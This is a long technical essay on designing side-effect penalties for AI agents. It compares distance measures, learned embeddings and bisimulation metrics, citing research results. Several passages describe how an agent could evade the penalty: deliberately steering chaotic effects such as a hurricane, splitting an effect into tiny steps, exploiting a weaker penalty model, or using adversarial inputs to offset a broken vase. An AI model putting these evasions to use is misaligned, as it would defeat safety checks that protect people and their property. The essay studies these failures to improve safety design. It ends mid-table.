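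Some distances give an agent a lower average penalty if it stays ignorant. Suppose a robot has to empty a tank into a river, and there is a 10% chance that the tank contains acid. A clean river counts as 0 and a poisoned one as 1. For a yes-or-no outcome, the energy distance is twice the square of the change in probability. If the robot empties the tank without looking, its penalty before multiplying by λ is 2 × 0.1² = 0.02. If it looks first and empties the tank whatever it finds, the penalty is 2 if there is acid and 0 if not, an average of 0.2, which is ten times higher for the same pollution. The earth mover's distance gives an average of 0.1 either way, so it removes this particular incentive to stay ignorant.

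The same squaring makes harm to unidentified people look tiny. Imagine an AI that runs a factory serving a million customers. In one case it knowingly lets a particular customer die. In the other it lets a single poisoned item leave the factory, and exactly one customer will die, but nobody can tell who. Ignoring all other deaths, the measures compare as follows:

| Measure | A known customer dies | One unknown customer dies |
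|---|---|---|
| Largest change in any one person's chance of dying | 1 | 0.000001 |
| Energy distance, added up over people | 2 | 0.000002 |
| Earth mover's distance, added up over people | 1 | 1 |

Somebody dies in both cases, but the energy distance is a million times smaller when the victim is unknown. A designer can correct this by taking the square root of each person's energy distance before adding them up, which gives about 1.4 in both cases, or by using the earth mover's distance. Adding the total number of deaths to the state would also help, but the designer would have to know in advance to count deaths.

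A very good predictor causes the opposite problem. As the AI learns more about the weather, its two distributions become narrower, and a small action that used to leave the probabilities unchanged begins to shift them. In the limit, each distribution shrinks to a single outcome. The earth mover's distance is then the plain distance between two exact states, and the energy distance is twice that. An AI with perfect foresight would therefore face the original noise again, because even a slight disturbance of the air would lead to a different, fully predicted hurricane season. Quantum randomness and the limits on forecasting make such foresight unlikely for the weather, but many systems are easier to predict, and in those the penalty for the same careful action could rise each time the model improves.

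### Butterfly effects on purpose

People usually hold one another responsible only for effects they could have foreseen. In the online discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, Victoria Krakovna raised the concern that every action is likely to have large effects that people can't foresee but an AI might. Unlike people, an AI could cause these effects on purpose, and if the penalty left them out, the AI could use them to have a large impact without being penalised.

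A reply in that discussion cited "Chaotic Hurricanes", a test case from Daniel Filan's *Test Cases for Impact Measures*, which he published in February 2019, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Daniel Filan Publishes Blog Post on Impact Measures* (2019). The AI that manages a port and wants a hurricane to close its rival shows why the problem matters.

The penalty for this plan is large if it uses the same beliefs as the AI's planning, because the AI chooses the plan expecting the hurricane to arrive. Suppose the rival port normally has a 1% chance of closing, and the plan raises that to 90%. The earth mover's distance for the closure is 0.89, while turning on a fan for no particular reason leaves it at about zero. This improves on the plain distance, which could give the fan and the plan the same saturated penalty. The penalty stays large even if the AI steers the storm by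 adjusting its actions day by day and can't say in advance what they will be, as long as it expects the port to close.

The protection disappears if the penalty relies on a weaker world model than the AI uses for planning. A designer might choose a separate model for the penalty, perhaps because people have tested it and trust it. Any effect that the AI can predict and that model can't then goes unpenalised. A similar problem arises with an agent trained by trial and error, which may learn that certain actions lead to reward without containing any explicit forecast that a penalty could use. Designers therefore have a reason to make the penalty's model at least as good as the agent's, although better prediction also brings back the penalties for accidental effects.

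The penalty can also miss effects that the chosen variables don't record. If the state includes only the number of hurricanes along a coast each year, moving one from an empty beach to a rival port doesn't change the state. Finer variables would record the move, but there would be more to predict and more cells to compare.

Under the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, an AI could also reduce the energy distance penalty for almost any effect by dividing it into small enough steps. Suppose the AI raises the chance that the port will close from 0 to 100% in 1,000 steps of 0.1 percentage points. The energy distance for each step is 2 × 0.001², so the total penalty is 0.002. Closing the port in a single step would give a penalty of 2. The earth mover's distance avoids this problem because it adds up to 1 in both cases. Taking the square root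 of each step's energy distance before adding also works.

The reply that mentioned "Chaotic Hurricanes" discussed a solution that doesn't depend on the distance. Its author was most hopeful about transparency techniques, which would let people examine an AI's internal workings and find out whether it is deliberately optimising some part of the world that it should leave alone. People could then distinguish an accidental hurricane from a planned one without relying on a change in probability. The author warned that this might first require several philosophical advances, including a better understanding of what optimisation is and how thoughts refer to things.

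### A test in the Game of Life

Another participant in the 2012 discussion suggested starting with Conway's Game of Life, which is much simpler than the real world. It is a grid of living and dead cells that all follow one rule. A living cell survives a step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. An AI would control a small square of the board, and researchers would run the game with and without the AI and compare the results. The rule involves no chance, but a change to one cell can spread across the board.

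*SafeLife 1.0* later built its grid worlds on the Game of Life, and its side-effect score is a practical way to compare distributions. The score averages each cell over many steps, once with the agent's actions and once without them, and then takes the earth mover's distance between the two averages.

A common pattern called a blinker shows why the averaging matters. It is a row of three living cells that switches between horizontal and vertical at every step. If an agent delays a blinker by one step, the boards with and without the delay never match again. The middle cell is alive on both, but at every step two other cells are alive only on one board and two only on the other, so the count of differing cells stays at 4. Over time, the middle cell is always alive and each of the other four cells is alive half the time on both boards, so the averages match. The score is therefore zero, as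 it should be, because nothing of interest has changed. If the agent destroys the blinker instead, the averages differ by a total of three cells.

Averaging over time can also hide whether a change is permanent. A cell that lives for the first half of the period and then dies for good has the same average as one that switches on and off throughout. Extending the period after the agent has finished reduces this problem, because the permanent state then makes up more of the average.

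The *SafeLife 1.0* experiments trained agents with a cruder penalty on changes in the state of the board, which penalises the agent for the delayed blinker at every step. Their poor results are therefore evidence about penalising raw state change in a world full of moving patterns. They did not test how an agent would behave if it were penalised with the time-averaged score itself. Training with that score would be slower, because each estimate requires running the board forward many steps with and without the agent's actions.

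## Do learned embeddings measure the changes that matter?

Comparing distributions removes the changes that an agent cannot predict, but a curtain that the robot opens on purpose still counts in full. A designer could try to discount such changes by passing the actual state and the baseline through a trained network and penalising the distance between the two resulting embeddings. The designer would hope that brighter daylight barely moves the embedding and a broken vase moves it a lot.

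The distance between embeddings is easy to measure because the usual metrics also work on them. But which changes affect that distance depends on what the embeddings record, and that depends on the task developers trained the network to do.

### What training makes a network keep

In an autoencoder, one network, the encoder, compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and another, the decoder, rebuilds an approximation of the image from that list. A common form of training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared error at each pixel. The list is too short to hold the whole image, so the encoder keeps whatever reduces the error most.

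Suppose the encoder can keep only one number about the robot's room. Half the training images are 5 brightness levels lighter than the rest, and the vase is broken in one image out of 100. As in the earlier pixel example, the daylight affects all 7,056 pixels, while breaking the vase changes 36 pixels by 60 levels each. Without information about the light, the decoder does best by drawing a brightness halfway between the two, which gives a total squared error of 7,056 × 2.5² = 44,100 per image. Without information about the vase, it can always draw the vase whole, which gives an error of 36 × 60² = 129,600 in one image out of 100, or 1,296 per image on average.

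The encoder's one number therefore represents the daylight. Breaking the vase doesn't change the embedding, so the penalty for it is zero, which is worse than with raw pixels. A longer embedding would help only if it had enough numbers to represent the vase as well as everything that affects more pixels. The striped curtain would take priority even over the daylight. If the curtain hangs one pixel further over in half the images, leaving out that shift adds 400 × 50² = 1,000,000 to the squared error per image.

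A network trained to recognise objects must give the same answer for a cup in sunshine and a cup in shade, so it does better if it ignores the light. Training is less likely to make it record whether the cup is chipped, unless chipped cups are a separate category. Self-supervised networks learn from unlabelled images, for example by putting the shuffled pieces of a picture back in order, and they keep whatever information helps with the task.

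Some world models use the current image's embedding and an action to predict the next image's embedding, rather than the image itself. This lets them leave out details that are hard to predict, such as the exact folds of a curtain. But if the encoder gave every image the same embedding, the predictions would be perfect and every distance would be zero. Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, describe two ways to prevent this collapse. Developers can use an existing image encoder and leave it unchanged, or add a training term that keeps the embeddings spread out.

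Embeddings can be spread out and still fail to record the right things. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) calls it "physical representation laziness" when an encoder avoids collapse but still omits physical variables the agent needs for planning.

Even a model that records everything and predicts it perfectly may have the wrong distances. Suppose a world model stores the curtain's position in one number and the vase's condition in another. If a developer multiplies the vase's number by 100 and adjusts the predictor to match, the predictions stay just as accurate, but breaking the vase may go from being a smaller change than opening the curtain to being a larger one. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) proves more generally that prediction alone does not determine which of two states is closer to a third, as long as the two lie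 in different directions from it. Accurate prediction is therefore no evidence that a model's distances are useful, though they may still be.

### An autoencoder in a side-effect penalty

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used an autoencoder in a penalty for SafeLife, a set of grid worlds based on the Game of Life. The agent first collected 100,000 images by moving at random. The researchers used these images to train an encoder that compresses each image into a single number.

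They used these numbers as rewards for an invented second task, and trained another network to estimate how much of that reward the agent could collect in future. The penalty is the difference between the estimate if the agent takes its chosen action and the estimate if it takes the null action, not the distance between the numbers themselves.

Turner and his co-authors also trained one agent without a penalty and another penalised for plain whole-state distance, roughly the number of cells that differed from the starting state. The side effects were disturbances to patterns of green cells, and they did not affect the task reward.

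| Task | Side effects under the encoder penalty, compared with no penalty | Agent with the whole-state distance |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells, few green patterns | 28% | Few side effects, but less reward than under the encoder penalty |
| Build grey cells, more green patterns | 63% | Fewer side effects, but less reward |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Far fewer side effects, but less reward |
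| Build grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | Usually earned no reward |

In the first three tasks, little changed unless the agent changed it, so the plain distance detected side effects well. In the last task, the random yellow cells added irrelevant variation, and the agent wandered without achieving anything. The agent with the encoder penalty earned 111% of the unpenalised agent's reward in that task.

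The encoder accounts for only part of this benefit. Turner and colleagues also replaced it with a random weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken image. In the task with yellow cells, this agent earned as much reward as the agent with the trained encoder and caused 48% fewer side effects than the unpenalised agent, although it reduced side effects only slightly in the other tasks. Much of the benefit must therefore have come from comparing what the agent could still achieve. Longer embeddings, of up to 64 numbers, mostly led to more side effects, apparently because the invented rewards became harder to learn.

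Readers of the paper worried that an autoencoder would miss small but very important changes. In a crowded world, the death of one person might hardly alter the encoding. Harm far from the agent might not show up either.

One proposal from that discussion would turn the method into a true distance penalty. The agent would simulate its candidate action followed by a series of null actions, then simulate only null actions, and be penalised for the difference between the two final encodings. This is the earlier fix for delayed harm, applied to embeddings instead of raw states. A related suggestion was to sample many futures and compare the distributions of their encodings, which would also deal with chaotic noise. But neither version can penalise the broken vase if the encoder doesn't represent the vase.

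### Similarity as people see it

Another way to judge an embedding is to check whether its distances agree with people's impressions. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) did this with a measure called LPIPS. LPIPS feeds two small image patches through a network and compares their activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes, at several layers. At each position, it scales the activations to a standard length and sums the squared differences, with an optional weight for each kind of activation. It then averages over all positions and adds up the results from each layer.

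Zhang and colleagues showed people a 64-by-64-pixel image patch and two distorted copies, and asked which copy was closer to the original. The distortions included blur, noise, colour shifts and the effects of real image-processing software. They scored each distance measure by how often it agreed with an individual person's answer. Random guessing would score 50%, and people agreed with one another 73.9% of the time. Euclidean distance between pixels scored 63.2%, and distances in three networks that classify photographs scored between 67.0% and 68.9%.

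The networks therefore closed between a third and a half of the gap between pixel distance and human judges. Self-supervised networks did about as well as the classifiers, while networks with random weights did little better than pixel distance. A later measure suggests that training may be unnecessary. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric*, Severo, Theis and Ballé (2023) compute an embedding by fitting a linear predictor to the image itself, with no neural network and no prior training.

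This agreement is encouraging for the curtain whose stripes shift by one pixel, but people in such tests are judging appearance. Zhang and colleagues chose small patches partly to keep the meaning of the scene from influencing people's answers, which took about three seconds each. They did not ask whether the change would matter to the owner of the room. They also point out that similarity has several senses, since a red circle resembles a red square in colour and a blue circle in shape.

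LPIPS also averages over positions, which is a further problem for a side-effect penalty. The vase covers 36 of the camera's 7,056 pixels, or about 0.5% of the image, so it gets roughly that share of the weight, however valuable it is.

### Steering by embedding distance

The largest body of evidence about embedding distances comes from robots and simulated agents that use them to reach a goal. The agent receives an image of the goal, samples many sequences of actions, and predicts the embedding that each would lead to. It refines the sequences whose predicted embeddings are closest to the goal's, carries out the first actions of the best one, and plans again. The agent uses the distance to move towards a reference state, whereas a penalty would use it to discourage moving away from one.

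Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, built such a planner on DINOv2, a self-supervised image network that gives each patch of an image its own embedding. They left DINOv2 unchanged and trained only the predictor. Their planner had a high success rate in four simulated tasks, which they tested with 50 pairs of start and goal. When they replaced the patches with encoders that summarise the whole image in one list, success usually fell sharply:

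| Encoder | Maze | Two rooms with a wall | Robot arm | Pushing a T-shaped block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, one list per image | 98% | 12% | 6% | 20% |
| R3M, one list per image | 94% | 34% | 40% | 42% |
| DINO, one list per image | 96% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| DINOv2, one list per patch | 98% | 96% | 92% | 90% |

The encoder affects the predictions as well as the distance, so these figures don't isolate the metric. Zhou and colleagues think the single lists lose spatial details, which would matter just as much to a penalty that has to detect a vase near the edge of a shelf.

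*V-JEPA 2* (2025) applied the approach to real robot arms. Its developers trained an encoder to predict missing parts of videos, using about 22 million videos and images. They then froze it and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The planner minimises the sum of absolute differences between the predicted embedding and the goal's. In two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, the robots reached a position in all trials, grasped a cup in 65% of them and grasped a box in 25%. They picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials and did the same with a box in 65%. Each figure averages ten trials per laboratory.

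Picking and placing required two intermediate goal images as well as the final one, and the developers had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. An embedding distance that needs a nearby goal and a suitable camera is useful for control, but it is far from a general measure of how different two situations are.

### Does the distance track the steps to the goal?

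Several studies in 2026 examined where these distances fail. Most concern LeWM, a world model that learns its encoder and predictor together. In TwoRoom, the simplest of its test environments, a dot moves between two rooms through a doorway. Only the dot's position varies in the image.

*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that LeWM reached 91% of goals 25 steps away in the recorded data but only 27% of those 75 steps away. For one goal, the paper also compares embedding distance with the length of the shortest path. Within 12 pixels of the goal, the two ranked positions in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.91. Over the whole environment, the correlation was −0.17. Some regions far from the goal had embeddings close to the goal's, and in every failed run examined, the dot became stuck in one region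 for the rest of the run.

Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, measured the same effect in a reproduction of LeWM:

| Actual distance between two positions | Average embedding distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.92 |
| 20–40 | 18.52 |
| 40–60 | 19.68 |
| 80–100 | 20.61 |
| 120–150 | 20.60 |
| 150–300 | 19.93 |

The embedding distance saturates even without chaos, and begins to fall beyond about 120 units. It also doesn't account for the wall. For positions equally far apart in space, embedding distances were about 4% smaller across the wall than within a room, even though the dot has to go through the doorway to reach the other side.

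A linear formula could still recover the dot's position from the embedding almost perfectly. When Singh planned with distances between the recovered positions, success on distant goals rose from 26% to 88%. Planning with a network that estimated the number of steps between two images raised it to 98%. On the original LeWM weights, however, the network reached 34%, while the recovered positions reached 70%. These results come from a single environment, with 50 test runs per success rate and one training run per model, but You and colleagues found the same flattening in all four of their tasks.

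You et al. suggest that the flattening occurs because the embeddings of real images lie near a curved surface within the space of all possible lists of numbers. Two states can therefore be close in a straight line but far apart along the surface. To measure distance along the surface, they link each training image to its nearest neighbours and add up the lengths of the links on the shortest route. With this distance, success on the farthest TwoRoom goals rose from 27% to about 95% without retraining. On block pushing and cube handling, success rose by about 15 percentage points, and many distant goals were still not reached.

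Measuring distance along the surface would not help if the vase barely affects the embedding. Pictures of the room with the vase whole and broken would be close neighbours, and the method uses straight-line distance between close neighbours.

Hu and colleagues show how a variable can be present in an embedding and still have almost no effect on distance. They call a direction's average contribution to squared distance its "metric leverage", and prove that it equals twice the variance in that direction. Suppose an embedding has 99 numbers that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and a 100th that is 0 when the vase is whole and 0.1 when it is broken. Anyone who reads the last number knows the vase's condition. But breaking the vase adds only 0.01 to the squared distance, while the squared distance between two random images is about 198.

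They also measured how well embedding distances agree in rank with differences in the variables relevant to each task, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. LeWM scored between 0.00 and 0.52 on five tasks, with its lowest score on a task that involves moving a cube. DINO-WM scored between 0.46 and 0.85 and did better than LeWM on four of the five. DINO-WM's result is the most encouraging for a side-effect penalty, because its encoder was not fitted to these tasks. Even so, at a score of 0.46, many large changes in the relevant variables still produce small embedding distances.

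### Why reaching goals is a different test

An agent can reach its goals using a distance that would miss most side effects. TwoRoom contains nothing to break, and the other environments contain only a few objects, most of which are part of the task. A robot that delivers a box but breaks a vase on the way would pass a test that checks only the box's position.

Planning also requires much less of the distance than a penalty does. The distance only has to rank candidate outcomes correctly, and the planner can correct mistakes by planning again as it gets closer to the goal. A penalty has to give each change a size that can be weighted by λ and traded off against task reward. Embedding distances are most reliable between similar states, which helps because a careful agent stays close to its baseline. But the task itself may move the state far from that baseline. Once the robot has carried a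 large box across the room, the distance may already be on the flat part of the curve, where a broken vase adds almost nothing to it or even reduces it.

Work on better planning may make embeddings less suitable for penalties. Hu and colleagues trained LeWM's distances to match differences in selected task variables, which raised its success rate by between 2.5 and 10.2 percentage points with one of their two search methods. *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (2026) reports better planning when distance is measured only over the part of the embedding that matters for planning. Both changes help the agent ignore anything irrelevant to its task, including most side effects. A designer could add the vase to the selected variables, but this again requires a list of things to protect.

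### Too sensitive and not sensitive enough

*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) states a condition for an embedding distance to be a fair substitute for D, the distance people care about between two states. The embedding distance must lie between aD and bD, where a and b are fixed positive numbers. It exceeds bD if the embedding is too sensitive and falls below aD if the embedding is not sensitive enough.

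If breaking the vase has a true distance of 2 and moving a cushion has a true distance of 0.1, the embedding ranks them correctly whenever b is less than 20 times a, since 2a is then greater than 0.1b. The condition is much stricter for changes that nobody minds, because their true distance is zero and the embedding must not move at all.

Singh's figures show a trained model that is too sensitive to small changes. Positions less than 20 units apart already had an average embedding distance that was 77% of the highest in the table. An agent penalised by distance in such an embedding would have little reason to prefer a small disturbance to a large one. Adversarial inputs are a more extreme case, in which changes to an image that people can hardly see greatly alter a network's output.

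An overly sensitive embedding can discourage useful work, and it can also give an optimising agent a way to evade the penalty. If a small pattern in the camera's view can move the embedding a long way, an agent that has broken the vase might use such a pattern to move the embedding back towards the baseline, offsetting the penalty without repairing anything.

An embedding that is not sensitive enough directly allows the agent to make large changes with little penalty. Published examples include LeWM's distances on the cube task and the misleading regions in TwoRoom. Suppose the robot's penalty uses an embedding in which moving the box adds 1 unit and breaking the vase adds 0.01. The short route scores 9.5 − 1.01λ and the detour scores 9 − λ. The robot breaks the vase if λ is below about 9.4 and stands still if it is higher. The detour can be the best choice for some λ only if breaking the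 vase adds more than about 0.056.

The agent can exploit this without understanding the embedding, because it compares many plans and chooses the one with the highest score, which favours plans whose harm the embedding does not capture. In TwoRoom, a similar search led the dot into regions where the distance was misleadingly low, and the mistake was obvious because the dot never arrived. A penalised robot that found such a plan would deliver the box and receive a low penalty, so the designer would have no sign that anything was wrong.

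A designer who thinks to look for the vase's condition can give it more weight if the embedding still contains it, but if the encoder has discarded it, as in the one-number autoencoder, no metric on the embedding can recover it.

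## Can a metric learn what to ignore from how the world responds to actions?

Most of the encoders discussed so far learned from images, and an image doesn't show which changes matter. An agent also knows what it did, what happened next and how much reward it received. Researchers have used this information to build metrics that ignore daylight and moving backgrounds without anyone having to list them. They wanted to help agents learn tasks, and a metric can do that without registering a broken vase.

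### Bisimulation metrics

Two states are bisimilar if, for every action, they give the same reward and have the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states. An agent could never tell them apart by the rewards it collects. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper that first appeared in 2004, pointed out that this test is too strict. A tiny difference in one probability separates two states that are alike for all practical purposes. They replaced the test with a distance, the bisimulation metric:

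d(s, s′) = max over actions a of [ (1 − γ) · |r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + γ · W(s, s′, a) ]

Here r is the reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and W is the earth mover's distance between the distributions of next states when action a is taken from s and from s′. Ferns and her co-authors also allow other weights, but 1 − γ and γ are the natural choice for an agent that discounts its rewards.

The definition is recursive because W uses d to measure how far probability moves between states. To compute d, a program starts with every distance at zero, puts these values into the right-hand side to get new ones, and repeats the substitution. Each round accounts for one more step into the future, and the distances converge.

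Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 when it pushes the box into place and nothing afterwards, with γ = 0.9. A room where the box needs one more push is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 away from a room where the box has arrived. If the box needs two pushes, the next push earns nothing in either room, so the distance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The room that needs two pushes is therefore closer to the finished room than the one that needs a single push, because the metric measures differences in future rewards instead of positions.

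Ferns and colleagues wanted to shrink large planning problems by merging similar states. Their metric limits the error from merging, because the best total reward an agent can expect from s differs from the best it can expect from s′ by at most d/(1 − γ). *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* extended the method to states described by continuous quantities.

### A broken vase at distance zero

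Two rooms might differ only in the vase, which is whole in one and broken in the other. If only the box earns reward, every action earns the same reward in both rooms, so the first round of the calculation leaves the distance between them at zero. Every later round does too, because the box moves the same way in both.

The 2004 paper contains a small example of this case, with four states, one action, and a single state that might carry a reward. If that reward is zero, all four states are bisimilar.

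A penalty based on this metric would be worse than useless. The box does not move in the inaction baseline, so delivering it adds the same distance by either route. As with a saturated distance, the robot never takes the detour, and this penalty applies only to the task itself.

Broken glass could still add to the distance if it got under the robot's wheels and delayed the box. But the distance would then reflect the delay, and a vase that broke well away from the robot's path would add nothing to it.

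Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) state in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* that a representation matching the bisimulation metric keeps only the variables that influence current or future reward. For example, a representation that a robot learns for walking will probably work for running too, but not for picking up objects, because it will ignore them. Dropping the other variables helps an agent with one task, but a side effect is by definition a change that the task didn't specify, so the metric discards most of what a penalty needs to measure.

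### Adding rewards to bring the vase back

A designer can make the vase affect the distance again by adding a reward that depends on it. Suppose the robot could also earn 1 point by putting a flower in an intact vase, ten steps after starting. The states with the whole and broken vases would then be 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.035 apart. If the robot instead earned a point at every step while the vase was whole, the distance would satisfy d = 0.1 + 0.9d, which gives d = 1, the largest possible value. The designer's choice of reward therefore determines both whether a broken vase counts and how much.

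Adding rewards takes less work than listing protected variables, because each reward covers every variable it depends on. A reward for arranging flowers also gives weight to the scissors, the water tap and the table. But somebody still has to think of each reward, and if none depends on the smoke alarm, the robot can disable the alarm without penalty. At the other extreme, rewards for every possible arrangement of dust would bring back the irrelevant variation of the raw state. Measures built on many goals face the same choice of which goals to include.

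If the designer could write down everything people value as a reward, the metric would work very well. States a distance d apart would differ in value by at most d/(1 − γ), so states close together would have similar values. In the flower example this limit is 0.35, exactly what the flower is worth ten steps ahead. But a designer with that reward could give it to the robot directly and would not need a penalty.

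### Learning the metric from images

The exact calculation compares every pair of states, which is impossible for camera images. Zhang and colleagues' method, deep bisimulation for control (DBC), instead trains an encoder so that the distance between two embeddings matches the difference in reward plus the discounted distance between the predicted next embeddings.

DBC also drops the maximum over actions and considers only what the agent currently does. This makes training practical, but it creates another way for the metric to leave out the vase. Even if the reward includes flower arranging, a robot that never arranges flowers gets the same reward whether the vase is whole or broken, so the distance between the two rooms can be zero.

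In 2020, DBC was a clear advance in ignoring distractions. Zhang and colleagues tested it on simulated robots with backgrounds that were plain or showed moving circles or natural videos. A method that reconstructs the image generally did best with plain backgrounds, but DBC did substantially better than the other methods with videos. In a driving simulator, DBC covered 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for an agent that learned directly from pixels and 107 for DeepMDP, which learns to predict rewards and its own future embeddings. Each method had three training runs in the driving test.

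The driving embeddings also show that the method discards differences between obstacles. They grouped together scenes with an obstacle on the right, whether it was a dark wall, a bright car or a truck. The reward penalised collisions by their force, so the type of obstacle didn't matter for the task, though it would matter a great deal to people in a car that was hit.

*Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) examines a further difficulty, which arises when rewards are mostly zero or constant. A robot rewarded only on delivery encounters almost no differences in reward along the way, so it has little evidence from which to learn distances.

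### A large test of the learned metrics

*Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tested how much these metrics contribute. It compared five methods that learn a metric, including DBC, with two that don't, DeepMDP and SAC. SAC is a standard algorithm that learns from reward alone. The tests covered 370 combinations of task and noise. In 20 tasks the agents received measurements of the robot's body mixed with random numbers, and in 14 they received images with various backgrounds.

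As well as task reward, Luo and colleagues measured a "denoising factor":

(N − P) / (N + P)

P is the average distance between embeddings of the same task state with different noise, and N is the average distance between embeddings of two randomly chosen observations. If a change in lighting moves the embedding by 1 and two random observations are 9 apart, the factor is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. A perfect encoder scores 1 because its P is 0.

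The metric methods SimSR and RAP each did best on most tasks of one kind, SimSR with body measurements and RAP with images. DBC consistently did worst, while SAC and DeepMDP were strong on both. Greyscale videos, the distraction earlier studies mostly used, were not much harder than plain backgrounds. This weakens the older evidence, since an agent could do well in those tests without a learned metric.

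Luo and colleagues then looked for the source of SimSR's advantage. It came largely from two other parts of the method. One is self-prediction, in which the encoder learns embeddings that predict the next embedding. The other is normalisation, which keeps the embeddings on a standard scale. When they added a common form of normalisation to DeepMDP, which already used self-prediction, it performed about as well as SimSR. These are the scores on four of the six tasks they examined, out of a maximum of 1,000:

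| Task | DeepMDP | DeepMDP with normalisation | SimSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot runs | 348 | 776 | 761 |
| Four-legged robot runs | 381 | 891 | 847 |
| Robot finger turns an object (hard) | 168 | 926 | 885 |
| One-legged robot hops | 31 | 195 | 234 |

They also trained separate encoders while a SAC agent collected the data, so that the encoders could not affect its behaviour. Encoders that learned only from a metric removed some noise, but less than an encoder that learned only from self-prediction. Adding a metric to self-prediction generally didn't help.

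Luo and colleagues confirm that the exact bisimulation metric removes this kind of noise perfectly, but these results concern approximate metrics, which lack that guarantee. For example, if the robot slows down when the light changes, the light affects its rewards, so a metric based on the robot's current behaviour can count the change in light. All the methods also struggled with still background images they had not seen in training, so new wallpaper might register as a large change.

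Self-prediction wouldn't force the encoder to represent the vase either, because an encoder that leaves the vase out can still predict its own next embedding and the reward for the box.

### Predicting the action

A designer can avoid depending on the task reward by identifying which parts of the world the agent influences. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, trained an encoder this way by having a network predict the agent's action between two successive observations from their embeddings. This is called an inverse dynamics model, because ordinary dynamics models predict the next observation from the action. Leaves moving in a breeze don't help predict the action, so training does not push the encoder to record them.

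Pathak and colleagues used the embeddings to reward an agent for exploring places it couldn't yet predict. In one test they replaced 40% of its view with white noise. The agent still learned to find its goal in a maze of rooms and corridors, while a similar agent that predicted pixels struggled.

In the household robot's room, the encoder can leave out the daylight and the curtain's movement in a draught, but it can also leave out the vase. When the robot drives through the vase, the robot's change of position is enough to show that it moved forward. At every later step, the vase is broken in both images, so it doesn't help identify the action. A one-step model can therefore infer the actions without recording whether the vase is broken, even though the robot broke it.

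A simple example shows how much information such a model can discard. Suppose a robot moves around a circle of 30 squares, numbered 0 to 29, and at each step goes forward one square, goes back one or stays put. To identify the action, the encoder only has to keep the remainder when the square's number is divided by 3. The remainder goes up by 1 when the robot moves forward (with 0 following 2), goes down by 1 when it moves back, and doesn't change when it stays put. Squares 0 and 15 are on opposite sides of the circle, but both have remainder 0, so the distance between their encodings can be zero.

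Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, found the same kind of error with a real robot arm that moved between nine positions. A one-step model merged three distant positions: centre-left, centre and centre-right.

### Looking more than one step ahead

Lamb and colleagues' solution, AC-State, predicts the first action from the current observation and one several steps later. On the circular track, a robot that ends up three squares forward after three steps must have started by going forward, and one that ends up three squares back must have started by going back. The remainder is the same in both cases, so the encoder has to record more. AC-State also limits the number of different embeddings, which removes details that don't help with the prediction. It identified all nine arm positions perfectly, despite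 a television, flashing lights and moving toys nearby.

This method can train the encoder to record the vase, because the vase's state helps identify the robot's first action. If the robot is back where it started after six steps and the vase is now broken, its first action was probably a move towards the vase. But the training data may contain few such examples. Suppose the robot records 100,000 steps, the longest gap between paired observations is 10 steps, and the vase breaks once and stays broken. Of about a million pairs, at most 55 start before the break and end after it. A designer would have to replace the vase many times during training for it to have much influence on the encoder.

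The proof that AC-State finds the right representation doesn't cover the vase either, because it assumes that the agent can get from any state it controls to any other within a fixed number of steps. Lamb and colleagues say this excludes irreversible changes, such as permanent damage to the robot. Breaking a vase that can't be mended violates the assumption in the same way.

Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024), in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, found errors in Lamb and colleagues' work on AC-State even where the assumption holds. Lamb and colleagues had claimed that looking D steps ahead is enough if the agent can get between any two states within D steps. The number needed can be much larger, but 2D² + D steps (210 for D = 10) are always enough unless the states repeat in a fixed cycle. If they do, AC-State can merge different states however far ahead it looks. Levine and colleagues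 corrected this by also training the encoder to predict its next embedding from the current one and the action.

Delayed damage makes it harder to choose a horizon. Suppose the robot nudges the vase, and it slides off its shelf 500 steps later. If vases in the training data break only in this way, a model's 10-step horizon never covers both an action and the resulting breakage. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) criticises multi-step models for needing a fixed horizon, and builds a recursive metric from information about actions instead of reward.

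A recursive metric has no fixed cut-off, but discounting can still make delayed harm add very little to the distance. Suppose a bisimulation metric uses γ = 0.99 and a reward for every step while the vase is whole. A nudge that breaks the vase 500 steps later then adds 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, to the distance, while breaking the vase at once adds 1. Simulating the future before measuring the distance would avoid this discounting.

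The guarantees of the multi-step theory don't always apply to newer work. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) uses a one-step inverse model for agents with continuous movements, and acknowledges that the published proofs cover only multi-step models with finite sets of states and actions.

### Separating what the agent can control

Other methods divide the state into parts. Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Denoised MDPs*, introduce theirs with a person who opens a curtain to let in sunlight and frightens a bird resting nearby. They sort the scene by whether the person can influence each part and whether it affects the goal:

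| | Affects the sunlight in the room | Doesn't affect it |
|---|---|---|
| The person can influence it | Curtain | Bird |
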